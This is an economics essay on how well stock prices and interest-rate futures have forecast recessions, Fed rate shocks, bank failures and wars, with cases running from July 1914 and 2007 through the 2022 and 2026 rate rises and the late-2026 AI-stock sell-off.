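AI companies' shares had already dropped sharply on 5 November, in what *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Associated Press, 2026) called a wipeout. *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% on 20 November, completing its worst week in more than 18 months. AI shares had driven the market's big gains that year, and because of their size they now drove the slide, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7%* (Associated Press, 2026).

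Most of the reasons Lichtenberg listed concerned one industry. Investors worried that companies would build data centers more slowly and pay more to borrow, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned, though the company soon reinstated him. Shares in four large chipmakers fell between 12% and 14% in a day. At midday, one analyst argued that money was leaving technology shares but not the stock market, because the Dow and the equal-weighted S&P 500 were up. By the close, the Dow was in a correction too.

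Most of Wall Street thought the economy was fine. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.1%, but it fell because the labor force shrank. The government also cut its estimates of job growth in September and October by a combined 78,000. Low unemployment isn't much reassurance, since unemployment is usually low just before a recession begins.

If the fall reflected only doubts about the distant profits of a few companies, it was weak evidence about output in 2027. But the AI companies' spending has become a large source of demand for construction, equipment and electricity. Zandi warned in October that lower share prices would make it harder to raise money for this spending, and that AI could become "the part of the economy that breaks" if interest rates stayed high. If he is right, even a fall confined to AI shares could be an early sign of a recession.

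It is too early to know whether the fall correctly signalled a recession. To count as correct, a recession would have to begin within 12 months of the October peak, by October 2027. About a third of the 10% falls since 1945 met that test. Because the NBER announces recessions with a delay, the result may not be clear until 2028.

### Do some industries' shares forecast better than the whole index?

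If a few companies can distort the index, a forecaster might do better by looking at industries separately. *Forecasting real activity using cross-sectoral stock market information* (Chatelais, Stalla-Bourdillon and Chinn, 2023) combined stock-market data from individual industries into a single indicator. This indicator predicted economic activity better than the overall stock market and the usual benchmarks did, including in out-of-sample tests.

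The indicator gives extra weight to upstream industries, which supply other businesses, and to "value" industries, whose shares are cheap relative to measures such as profits. Upstream industries are a natural choice because their customers cut orders when they expect to produce less. The formula from the previous section suggests why value shares might help too. If investors require a return of 7%, a value share that will pay 6 next year, with payments growing by 1% a year, is worth 100. A growth share that will pay 2 next year, with payments growing by 5% a year, is also worth 100.

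| Event | Value share falls by | Growth share falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Investors require 8% instead of 7% | 14% | 33% |
| A recession cuts payouts by a quarter for two years | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The recession does three times as much damage to the value share, and the higher discount rate less than half as much. A fall in value shares is therefore more likely to reflect expected business conditions over the next few years. This fits the paper's finding that its indicator works because it filters out changes in the returns investors require, along with the part of expected profits that comes from abroad.

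The filter would have been useful in 2020, when share prices recovered within months of the pandemic crash while the economy remained weak. Chatelais and colleagues attribute part of that gap to lower interest rates and strong earnings at technology companies, neither of which meant that the wider economy had recovered.

In October 2026, banks and industrial companies were falling while the S&P 500 set records, so an indicator of this kind may have pointed to a weaker economy than the index did. But an investment manager quoted by Randall blamed the weakness on inflation and higher interest rates, so it was not necessarily a sign of recession. Such an indicator also relies on past data to identify which industries matter, and Stock and Watson found that indicators chosen for their past success often stop working.

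## Have share prices anticipated interest-rate shocks?

A lasting one-percentage-point rise in the return investors require reduces a share's value far more than an ordinary recession does, so shareholders have at least as much reason to watch for higher interest rates as for a recession. An expected rate rise does little harm on the day it happens, because investors have already marked prices down for it. The damage comes from a rate shock, a change in interest rates or their expected path that markets had not priced in. Share prices anticipate a shock only if they move before traders in bonds and interest-rate futures revise their expectations.

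### How a futures price becomes a forecast

An interest-rate futures contract depends on the average overnight rate over a month, but the Fed usually changes rates partway through, so the price reflects both the old rate and the new one. CME, the exchange where these contracts trade, uses such prices to calculate its published odds of a Fed rate change, as EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026) explains.

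Take the Fed's decision of 16 September 2026. The new rate applied from the next day, so September had 16 days at the old rate and 14 at the new one. Futures put the odds of a quarter-point rise at 93% the day before, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*. If the overnight rate was 3.63% at that point, traders expected an average of 3.63 + 0.93 × 0.25, or 3.8625%, after the meeting. For the whole month they expected:

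(16 × 3.63 + 14 × 3.8625) / 30 = 3.7385%

Once the Fed had announced the rise, the expected average became 3.7467%. The difference is tiny because the new rate covered less than half of the month. To find the surprise in the decision itself, researchers scale it up:

policy surprise = change in the implied rate × D / (D − d)

D is the number of days in the month, and d is the number at the old rate. Here the surprise is 0.0082 × 30 / 14, or 0.0175 percentage points. That is 7% of the quarter-point rise, and traders had already priced in the other 93%.

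Many studies measure the change from ten minutes before the announcement to twenty minutes after it, so that little other news can affect it. They also use contracts that run about a year ahead, because the Fed can surprise traders with a hint about later meetings even when that day's decision is what they expected.

The interest-rate path implied by futures prices is an average, so a path with two cuts in a year could mean that traders are fairly sure of two, or that they are evenly divided between none and four.

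### How shares respond to a surprise

The standard estimate of how shares react to Fed decisions comes from *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* (2005), by Kenneth Kuttner and Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed. They split each decision between 1989 and 2002 into the part that futures traders had expected and the part that surprised them. An unexpected quarter-point cut raised broad share indexes by about 1%, while the expected part of a decision had no clear effect. Even on the days of decisions, surprises explained only about 17% of the movement in share prices.

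In the earlier example of a share worth 100, a quarter-point change in the required return would move the price by about 0.5 if it lasted two years and by about 6 if it lasted forever. The 1% response is much closer to the first figure, so investors seem to treat most surprises as temporary, though they react by more than the interest saved over a year or two. Bernanke and Kuttner attributed the largest part of the response to a change in the extra return investors required on shares, and very little to interest rates directly.

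By their estimate, the surprise of September 2026 should have lowered share prices by less than 0.1%. The S&P 500 fell 0.4% that day, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Stocks dip after Fed interest rate hike* (2026). The estimate covers only the September rise and leaves out the Fed's suggestion that more might follow. Moves of 0.4% are also common on days without any Fed news.

These price reactions are not evidence of foresight. If shareholders had known what the Fed was about to do, prices would have moved before it acted, not afterward.

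### Shares rise before unexpectedly high rates

Share prices contain some information about future interest-rate surprises. In *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification*, Bauer and Swanson (2023) tried to predict the surprises in Fed announcements since 1988 from six measures that were public the day before: the latest surprise in the jobs report, job growth over the past year, the S&P 500's return over the past three months, and recent changes in the yield curve, commodity prices and the balance of risks implied by bond options. Together these explained roughly a sixth of the variation in surprises. If futures prices had fully reflected public information, and traders had wanted no reward for risk, the figure should have been close to zero.

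Bauer and Swanson found that share prices tended to rise before the Fed set interest rates higher than traders expected, and to fall before it set them lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shareholders had foreseen the shocks. Unexpectedly high rates hurt share prices, so shareholders who saw them coming would have sold, and prices would have fallen beforehand.

Bauer and Swanson's explanation is that good economic news lifts share prices and also leads the Fed to raise rates, and that traders had underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to such news. Share prices could therefore have predicted the rate surprises even if shareholders weren't thinking about the Fed. A rival explanation is that the Fed knows things about the economy that traders don't, and reveals them through its decisions. Bauer and Swanson prefer their own explanation because public data predict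 the surprises, which the Fed's private information would not explain.

A sixth is also modest, and share prices accounted for only part of it. The surprises are typically a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a rule that predicts some of them could still be useless for predicting an upheaval like that of 2022.

### Falling shares and rate cuts

The link between falling shares and later rate cuts is much larger. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) covers the period since the mid-1990s. If shares fell by 10% between Fed meetings, the Fed cut its rate by about a third of a percentage point more than usual at the next meeting, and by about one and a quarter points over the following year. Rises in share prices had no comparable effect. Investors call this pattern the "Fed put", after the put option, a contract that protects its owner against a fall in prices.

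The Fed might have been responding to the same bad news as shareholders, or to the fall in shares itself. To find out, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen read the minutes and transcripts of Fed meetings. Officials discussed the stock market mostly because they worried that households would spend less after losing money on shares. They also used share prices to forecast the economy, but less often. When shares fell, the Fed's growth forecasts tended to fall too, and Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found little sign that the Fed cut rates by more than those forecasts justified.

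An earlier study, *Measuring the Reaction of Monetary Policy to the Stock Market* (Rigobon and Sack, 2003), addressed the same problem statistically by comparing calm periods with ones in which share prices swung widely. Rigobon and Sack used the change in the link between share prices and interest rates to estimate how strongly the Fed responds to share prices, separately from how share prices respond to interest rates. They estimated that a 5% fall in the S&P 500 raised the likelihood of a quarter-point cut by about half.

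So a forecaster can reasonably expect lower rates after a sharp fall in shares. But officials may cut rates partly because shares have fallen, and they would do so even if the sellers had been wrong about everything. The relationship also comes from decades of low inflation, when the Fed could cut without much risk. Applying it mechanically to the 25% fall of 2022 would have meant forecasting cuts of about three percentage points within a year.

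### The shock of 2022

At the end of December 2021, the Fed's target range was 0–0.25%, and futures for December 2022 implied an overnight rate of about 0.8%. Traders therefore expected about three quarter-point rises over the year. Consumer prices had already risen by 6.8% in the year to November. The Fed raised rates seven times in 2022, by a total of 4.25 percentage points, more than five times what traders had expected.

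Shareholders did no better at anticipating the rate rises. The S&P 500 closed at a record 4,797 on 3 January 2022, ten weeks before the first of them. Two days later the minutes of the Fed's December meeting showed officials discussing earlier and faster rises, and the index fell 1.9%.

The table compares the index with the median forecast that Fed officials published at every second meeting.

| Fed meeting ended | Target range after the meeting | Officials' median forecast for end-2022 | S&P 500 relative to the January record |
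|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2021 | 0–0.25% | 0.9% | Record not yet reached |
| 16 March 2022 | 0.25–0.5% | 1.9% | 9% below |
| 15 June 2022 | 1.5–1.75% | 3.4% | 21% below |
| 21 September 2022 | 3–3.25% | 4.4% | 21% below |
| 14 December 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 4.4% | 17% below |

By the day before the Fed's first rise, shares had already lost 11%. They fell before the Fed's actual rate changed, but at the same time as rate expectations, because traders had been raising their forecasts for interest rates since early January. Between June and September, officials raised their own rate forecast by a full percentage point, yet the index ended the period almost where it began.

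Share prices reached their low on 12 October 2022. The Fed raised rates by another 2.25 percentage points after that, finishing in July 2023, but futures prices already reflected most of those increases by October. An investor who waited for the Fed to finish would have missed much of the recovery. The bear market wrongly signalled a recession, but it was a reasonable response to higher interest rates, as the 10-year Treasury yield rose from 1.5% to 3.9% during 2022.

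The officials who set the rate were just as wrong about it as the traders. They forecast 0.9%, almost the same as the rate implied by futures prices. Both groups had expected inflation to subside largely on its own, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the forecast was right.

### From two cuts to a rise in 2026

The Fed cut rates three times in late 2025, to 3.5–3.75%. Just before its January 2026 meeting, futures implied two more cuts during the year, with 45% odds of one in June, according to Morningstar's *What to Expect from the January US Fed Meeting*. Two cuts would have brought the range to 3–3.25%. Advisor Perspectives' *What Aren't the Markets Considering for 2026?* called the expected cuts one of the main points of agreement in markets and urged investors to consider that they might not come. A few forecasters already doubted them. Morningstar's *What's Next for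 the US Fed in 2026?* quotes David Doyle of the financial group Macquarie, who expected a better job market and no cuts.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and tankers stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's crude oil. Reuters' *Iran fallout pushes market views of next Fed rate cut further away* (2026) reported that within days traders had pushed back the expected date of the next cut. For about two weeks, they still expected the Fed to look past higher oil prices. Then, over five days in March, the implied chance of a rate rise by September went from zero to about 75%, according to CTV News. The strategist Ryan Detrick wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "A month ago, no one would have believed this."

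The market's odds kept changing after that.

| Date in 2026 | What futures prices implied | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Two cuts during the year | Close to its level at the end of 2025 |
| Second half of March | About a 75% chance of a rise by September | Near its low for the year |
| 13 August | No rise in September | Record close of 7,799 |
| 15 September | 93% chance of a rise the next day | Slightly below the August record |
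| 31 October | 71% chance of a rise in December | Below its record of 6 October |
| 18 November | A rise in December all but certain | Two days from closing in a correction |
| 5 December | 3.2 quarter-point rises within 12 months | About 7,300 |

Traders had therefore been right in March and wrong in August. In March they were even ahead of the Fed, whose officials were not then expecting a rise, according to Axios' *Futures markets bet on an interest rate increase* (2026). By mid-August, mild producer-price figures had persuaded traders that the Fed would not raise rates in September, which The Straits Times' *S&P 500 notches record-high close as US rate-hike worries ease* (2026) gave as a reason for that day's record. But three of the Fed's twelve voters had wanted a rise in July, and Roytburg describes the August inflation report, in which prices rose four times as fast as in July, as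 the last straw.

On 16 September the Fed raised its range to 3.75–4%, its first increase since 2023. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, cites both the energy surge from the war and inflation that had been above the Fed's 2% target for nearly six years.

The January path was wrong partly because of a war, and nobody trading interest-rate futures could have been expected to know when it would start. But Detrick pointed out that inflation worries had been growing before then. In August the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, said that prices had risen by more than 3% in 54% of the categories in the Fed's preferred index, so oil was not the whole problem. Traders also seem to have misjudged the Fed. They had expected President Trump to choose a chair who favored lower rates, and they had priced the first cut for the summer, after the new chair's arrival.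 Warsh then led a unanimous vote to raise rates. Bauer and Swanson describe a similar mistake, in which traders underestimate how strongly the Fed will respond to economic news.

Share prices gave no useful warning. The S&P 500 fell in March, when traders were already repricing rates, to about 7% below its level at the end of 2025. It then climbed 23% to its October record as expectations shifted from falling interest rates to rising ones. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.28% on the day of that record, according to Choe, but fast-growing profits outweighed the effect of higher yields. The valuation formula allows for this. If the next payout on the share in the earlier example rises from 4 to 5 while the required return rises from 7% to 7.5%, the share's value rises from 100 to 5 / 0.045, or 111.

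The November correction was not a delayed response to higher long-term rates either. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.01% on 4 December, according to the Associated Press, lower than at the October peak in shares. Investors did worry about higher borrowing costs for AI companies, but that concern was more about credit than about Treasury yields.

The correction is also a recent exception to the Fed put. The Fed left rates unchanged on 28 October by ten votes to two, and futures then implied a 70.7% chance of a rise in December, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026). By 18 November, after shares had fallen for several days, traders had fully priced in a rise. EconoTimes' *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied Probability* (2026) reported that prediction-market traders put the chance at 95% late in the month. With inflation well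 above target, traders did not expect the Fed to support share prices.

On 5 December, Yardeni reported that markets had fully priced in a rise to 4–4.25% at the meeting ending on 9 December, with a 4.4% chance of a half-point move instead. Futures implied a rate of about 4.7% at the end of 2027, while the median Fed official had forecast 4.1% in September. If the December rise comes, the Fed will end 2026 a full point above the path that market prices implied in January, a large error but less than a third of the one for 2022.

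### Silicon Valley Bank

Rate shocks are especially dangerous for banks, which fund long-term bonds and loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond when yields are 1.5%, and yields then rise to 4%, the bond is worth only about $80, because buyers can get much more interest elsewhere. Suppose the bank has $100 of assets, owes depositors $92, and holds half its assets in such bonds. It has lost about $10, more than the $8 that belonged to its shareholders.

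US accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it says it will hold the bonds to maturity, when the government or other borrower repays them in full. The bank must still publish the bonds' current market value, so shareholders can find the unrealized loss in its accounts.

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups, took in a large volume of deposits in 2020 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The annual report that its parent company filed on 24 February 2023 valued its held-to-maturity bonds at $91 billion and gave their market price as $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was nearly as large as the company's $16 billion of shareholders' equity. The company's report for the third quarter of 2022 had already shown a slightly bigger loss.

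Shareholders had noticed that something was wrong. The company's shares fell by 66% in 2022, compared with 19% for the S&P 500, although a slump among start-ups was another good reason to sell. But the shares then rose by 16% between the start of 2023 and 8 March, when the company had a market value of about $16 billion. Subtracting the unrealized losses on those bonds from its book equity would have left only about $1 billion before tax.

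That gap has a reasonable explanation. A bank that pays its depositors little interest becomes more profitable when rates rise, and it loses nothing on its bonds if it can hold them until they are repaid. Both arguments depend on depositors staying. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On the evening of 8 March, the company announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day its shares fell 60% and depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

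The shares had closed at $268 before the announcement. That price would make sense if investors valued the shares at $282 as long as depositors stayed, and put the chance of a collapse at 5%. One failure can't prove that 5% was too low. But the price clearly contained no warning, even though the figures behind the failure had been public for months.

The losses were spread across the banking system. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2023) estimated that, at the new interest rates, US banks' bonds and loans were worth $2.2 trillion less in total than the banks' accounts showed. The average bank's assets had lost about 10% of their value. A tenth of banks had larger losses than Silicon Valley Bank relative to their size, but only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. The paper also estimated that if half of all uninsured depositors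 had withdrawn their money, nearly 190 banks would have been at risk of being unable to repay even their insured depositors.

These figures leave out the value of low-interest deposits, so they make banks look weaker than they were if customers stayed. Most customers did, and only a handful of banks failed that year. Investors who treated the losses at a typical bank as survivable were right. Investors had more trouble telling which banks were in danger, because that depended on how depositors would behave, which couldn't be calculated from bond prices.

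### Are the errors in futures systematic?

Forecasters can correct for errors in interest-rate futures if the errors usually run in the same direction, as they seemed to for a long time. From the late 1980s to the mid-2000s, futures on average implied higher rates than the Fed went on to set. Piazzesi and Swanson (2008), in *Futures Prices as Risk-Adjusted Forecasts of Monetary Policy*, found that the gap was widest when the economy was weak, and that job growth and bond spreads predicted it well. They interpreted the gap as a risk premium. Buyers of these contracts made unusually high profits in recessions, so on this interpretation they must have demanded extra compensation for risk at those times. This is surprising because the contracts pay off when rates fall, which makes them valuable in a recession, and buyers might therefore be expected to accept a lower average profit.

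Schmeling, Schrimpf and Steffensen (2022), in *Monetary Policy Expectation Errors*, reached a different conclusion using surveys of professional forecasters. Survey forecasts include no reward for risk, so the gap between a futures rate and the survey forecast is the risk premium, and the gap between the survey forecast and the actual rate is a mistake. If futures imply 4%, forecasters expect 3.9% and the Fed sets 3%, the premium accounts for 0.1 points and the mistake for 0.9. Mistakes explained most of the profits on futures, and the premium was negligible. Investors' main mistake was to underestimate how aggressively the Fed would cut rates after large negative shocks.

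Investors can repeatedly err in one direction without being irrational. Severe downturns are rare, and the Fed responded to several of them more forcefully than it had to earlier ones, so investors had few cases to learn from. Also, anyone who picks out the periods when rates fell furthest in hindsight will find that futures had implied rates that were too high, because traders are least likely to have fully priced in large moves. To profit from the pattern, a forecaster would have needed to recognize those periods as they began.

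The errors have since changed direction, and the rates that futures implied for 2022 were far too low. In the weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, futures implied that the Fed would cut rates to about 4% by the end of 2023, but it raised them to 5.25–5.5%. At the start of 2024 they implied cuts of about 1.5 percentage points, and the Fed cut by one point. The path implied in January 2026 was also too low. A forecaster who had learned from the earlier decades to expect lower rates than futures implied would have been further off each time.

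## Which dangers have markets failed to price?

Interest-rate traders failed to anticipate most of the rate rises of 2022, and shareholders in Silicon Valley Bank showed little alarm two days before regulators closed the bank. Such errors are easy to see afterward, but a bad outcome doesn't prove that the market mispriced the risk.

### Telling a wrong price from bad luck

Suppose a share index would be worth 100 if there were no danger of war, and 60 once war broke out. If the chance of war is 5%, and investors want no extra reward for the risk, the index should trade at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60, or 98. When war comes, it falls by 39%. If investors had ignored the danger, it would have traded at 100 and fallen by 40%. The two falls are almost the same size, so the size of a crash is almost no evidence of whether investors had priced the danger.

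The evidence has to come from elsewhere. The public record shows what investors could have known, and they can't be blamed for ignoring facts that nobody had published. We can also sometimes infer from the price how likely investors thought a danger was. If the index in the example had already slipped from 100 to 90, it would have fallen a quarter of the way to 60, its level in a war, which implies a 25% chance of war.

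A long series of cases is better than any single one for judging whether markets priced a danger correctly. Suppose investors put the chance of disaster at 5% in each of 20 unconnected scares, and disaster follows five of them. If 5% was the true chance each time, the probability of five or more disasters was only about 1 in 400.

Attitudes to risk complicate all of this. Muir (2019), in *Is Risk Mispriced in a Credit Boom?*, writes the risk premium as a product:

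risk premium = quantity of risk × price of risk

The quantity of risk is how likely and how large the losses are, and the price of risk is how much compensation investors want for bearing each unit of it. If share prices are high just before a crash, investors may have underestimated the losses or been unusually willing to bear them. Only underestimating the losses is a mistake, but as in the dispute between Fama and Shiller, economists cannot tell from prices alone which it was. They call this the joint hypothesis problem, because any test of whether a price is right also tests a theory of what the right price is.

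Even investors who don't mind risk at all have no reason to hold shares if they expect them to earn less than cash. So if shares reliably earn less than cash after some public warning sign, investors have probably overlooked something.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Less than six weeks later Europe's great powers were at war. London was then the world's biggest capital market, and *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) collects weekly government bond yields from *The Economist* for the months around the assassination. The last two columns below convert the yields into price changes, assuming every bond pays interest forever.

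| Government | Yield on 26 June | Yield on 24 July | Yield on 31 July | Price change, 26 June to 24 July | Price change, 24 to 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% | 0% | −6.2% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% | −2.7% | +1.4% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% | 0% | −2.6% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% | −5.8% | −2.5% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% | −1.3% | −3.9% |

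A day after Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, British and Russian bond yields were exactly where they had been before the assassination nearly four weeks earlier. The earliest mention of possible financial damage that Ferguson could find in the English-language press was on page 19 of *The Times* of 22 July.

Only Austrian bonds had fallen much, by 5.8%. By the end of the year they had lost 23%. If investors had expected a general war to cause a loss of that size, the 5.8% fall would mean they had raised their estimate of its probability by about 25 percentage points. But a small war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would also have hurt Austrian bonds, and the unchanged Russian yield suggests investors had that war in mind.

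Then the market fell sharply within days. The interest rate on first-class commercial bills, a form of short-term business credit, rose from about 2.6% to 5% in the last week of July. Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July, and the London and New York exchanges closed on 31 July. London's did not reopen until January. Even this late drop in prices was only partly a forecast of war. Foreign debtors had stopped sending money to London, banks were calling in their loans, and brokers who had bought shares with borrowed money had to sell.

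Investors knew how much damage a great war would do. In *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, Ferguson (2005) quotes the editors of *The Economist*, who thought it obvious that war would force governments to borrow heavily and push up interest rates. Any mistake investors made was therefore about the chance of war, which had worried them less and less for decades. The published version of the study (Ferguson, 2006) found that political events affected the London bond market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

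Staying calm had served investors well. In the decade before 1914, a series of crises over Morocco and the Balkans had ended without a war between the great powers, and anyone who sold during each one would have gained little. Well-informed people also expected peace. Henry Noel Brailsford, who had just helped to investigate the Balkan wars, believed "there will be no more wars among the six great powers". *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that improvements in the borrowing countries' finances explain part of the fall in yields, but leave an important part unexplained.

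Ferguson's conclusion is more about historians than foolish investors. He concludes that historians, who know the war happened, have made it look far more likely than it was. John Maynard Keynes went further in 1937 and argued that nobody could assign a probability to a European war.

Bond yields don't show how wrong investors were. British bonds lost 9.3% by the end of 1914. If investors had expected war to cause a loss of that size, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of war should have lowered the price by just under 1% and raised the yield from 3.33% to 3.36%. British yields had ranged from 3.29% to 3.39% since early June, so such a small change would have been impossible to detect. But British bonds went on to lose 46% of their real value by 1920. If investors had foreseen such a long and costly war, the same ten-point rise would have moved yields noticeably. They may have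 underestimated the length of the war as badly as its likelihood.

### Have investors kept underestimating wars?

Investors did not repeat the error in the 1930s. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds started to slide in 1935. By October 1938 *The Economist* thought that nearly everyone in London's financial district had seen a strong possibility of war. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (Waldenström and Frey, 2007) found that Nordic government bond yields jumped suddenly around the main war-related events. This suggests that investors there perceived a growing threat between 1938 and early 1940, although historians have generally held that hardly anyone in those countries did.

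Ferguson suggests that investors learn from the last war and forget it after about 25 years. The economist Hélène Rey, in a comment on Ferguson's paper, objected that it relied on only four cases and that each supported a different conclusion. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for instance, the Dow fell by about 2% on the day President Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles, and by another 2% the day after. No war came, and the small fall may have been about right, though investors look complacent for a week in which nuclear war was possible. It's also unclear what they would have gained by selling shares ahead of a nuclear war.

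A much larger study, Chadefaux's *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017), found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war. It used government bond yields to estimate how likely people at the time had thought each war between 1816 and 2007 was, including civil wars.

Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, dispute this inference, arguing that the swings in bond prices when violence breaks out are what we would expect from efficient markets in which investors started with reasonable beliefs. In the example above, the index falls by 39% when war breaks out even though investors had estimated the probability of war correctly. A researcher who looks only at wars that happened will always find that investors gave them less than a 100% chance. A proper comparison would also include the scares that didn't lead to war, and would specify what investors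 believed beforehand.

Warnings about political danger don't have a good record either. Ferguson wrote a 2008 paper partly to argue that investors were neglecting such dangers. In it he cited the political scientist Graham Allison, who thought a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city was more likely than not by 2014 if policies didn't change. No such attack happened, but a financial crisis that began with American mortgages did hit investors in those years.

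### The 2007 share peak and the market for safe bonds

Shareholders already knew about the mortgage problem when the S&P 500 peaked on 9 October 2007, two months before the recession began. In August, defaults on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, had caused a shortage of cash in financial markets. But shareholders didn't know where the losses would end up, and many of those losses were in bonds with the highest possible credit rating.

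Banks made these bonds by pooling loans and selling ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranches absorb the first losses, and the senior ones lose money only after the junior ones are worth nothing. Coval, Jurek and Stafford describe in *The Economics of Structured Finance* how this process turned mortgages and other risky loans into securities that most investors saw as virtually free of risk.

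Suppose a simplified senior security backed by 100 loans pays $100 unless more than 20 of them default, in which case it pays nothing. Each loan has a 5% chance of default in normal times and a 30% chance in a slump. In normal times about five loans default, and more than 20 almost never do. In a slump about 30 default, and the security is almost certain to pay nothing. If the chance of a slump is 1%, the security has about a 1% chance of default, even though each loan has a chance of more than 5%. Pooling has removed the risk specific to individual borrowers but not the risk of a slump, which is when nearly all of the security's losses would occur.

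A credit rating measures how likely a bond is to default, or how much its owner should expect to lose, but not the economic conditions in which the loss would come. Salmon's *Why Highly-Rated CDO Tranches are a Bad Bet* compares two bonds with the same low chance of default. One defaults at random, and the other only in an economic catastrophe. Investors should pay less for the second, because it defaults when they may also have lost their jobs and much of the value of their shares.

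For example, suppose a slump has a 1% chance of happening, and investors will pay 3 cents today for a dollar they receive only if it happens and 97 cents for a dollar they receive only if it doesn't. The first dollar pays 1 cent on average, so, ignoring interest, investors will pay three times its expected value.

| Bond that promises $100 | Chance of default | When it defaults | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
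| Ordinary company bond | 1% | At random | 0.99 × (3 + 97) = $99 |
| Senior security | 1% | Only in a slump | $97 |

The senior security should sell at a discount of $3 instead of $1. An investor who relies only on the rating will pay $99 for it and receive a third of the proper compensation.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, tested whether investors had made this mistake. They studied pools of corporate debt rather than mortgages because senior tranches of a standard index of default insurance on large companies had regular market prices. They used options on a share index, which are in effect bets on how far the market will fall, to work out what investors would pay for a dollar in a slump. They then priced the tranches using those figures.

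From 2004 to 2007 the senior tranches paid about the same credit spread as ordinary company bonds with the same rating. An investor who bought a top-rated tranche could have earned four to five times that spread by taking a comparable risk in the options market. The gap remained large even when Coval and colleagues assumed that the share market could not fall more than 60% over five years, so it did not depend on a crash worse than any in American history.

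This evidence is more persuasive than pointing to a crash, because options traders and buyers of senior tranches priced the danger of a slump differently. A general willingness to take risks would have lowered both prices. The timing also strengthens the case, since the first draft dates from March 2007, before the crisis, although the figures here come from an October 2008 revision.

However, the result depends on the method used to translate option prices into tranche prices, which economists have challenged. As *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* recounts, Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang objected that Coval and colleagues had assumed all defaults come at the end of five years, even though the price of the most junior tranche depends on when they happen. The paper's own model, in which investors fear rare economic disasters, accounts for the prices of senior tranches both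 before and during the crisis. If that model is right, investors had allowed for a disaster but thought it very unlikely.

### Did investors expect a rescue?

Another defense is that investors foresaw the losses but expected somebody else to bear them. Banks' lenders had good reason to expect this. When the investment bank Bear Stearns failed in March 2008, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Reserve bailed out its creditors. The price of a bank's bonds reflects the chance that lenders lose money, not the chance that the bank fails, so the price can be fair and still be useless as a forecast.

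Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter (2019), in *Foreseen Risks*, show how lending booms could precede crises even if bankers forecast the economy correctly. In their model, the government guarantees deposits, so banks can borrow cheaply, and the right to keep doing so is valuable. While prospects are good, a bank avoids risks that might make it lose that right. As a crisis becomes more likely, the right is worth less, and the bank's shareholders do better from riskier loans because they keep the gains while the government covers part of the losses.

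Some facts from the years before 2008 fit this account. In the University of Michigan's survey, the share of Americans who said it was a bad time to buy a house rose from 2004 and peaked in 2007. Banks' market value fell sharply relative to their book value before the crisis. All 12 large banks that Gomes and colleagues examined used capital to buy back their own shares in the run-up to the crisis. Gomes and colleagues accept that some people may have neglected the risk as well.

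The rescue defense is much weaker for shareholders. Rescuers usually protect depositors first and shareholders last. US depositors in the early 1930s lost only 2.7% of their money, although 39% of banks failed. Any benefit shareholders do get from a guarantee is included in the returns they earn. A guarantee could therefore justify a high share price, but it gives investors no reason to hold bank shares that will do worse than cash on average.

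### February 2020

The S&P 500 closed at another record on 19 February 2020, in the month that the expansion ended. China had sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency a week later. By the day of the record, the WHO had counted about 2,000 deaths and 75,000 confirmed cases of the new coronavirus, with fewer than 1,000 of the cases outside China. Nobody knew how far the virus had spread undetected, and Italy found its first large outbreak on 21 February.

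The public therefore knew about the danger but not how large it was. The index then lost 33.9% in less than five weeks. If investors had known that a pandemic would cut share prices by 34%, and had put its chance at 10%, shares should have been trading about 3.4% lower than they otherwise would. Shares had gained almost 5% since the start of the year, but that doesn't rule out a discount of 3%, because nobody can say where they would have traded without the virus.

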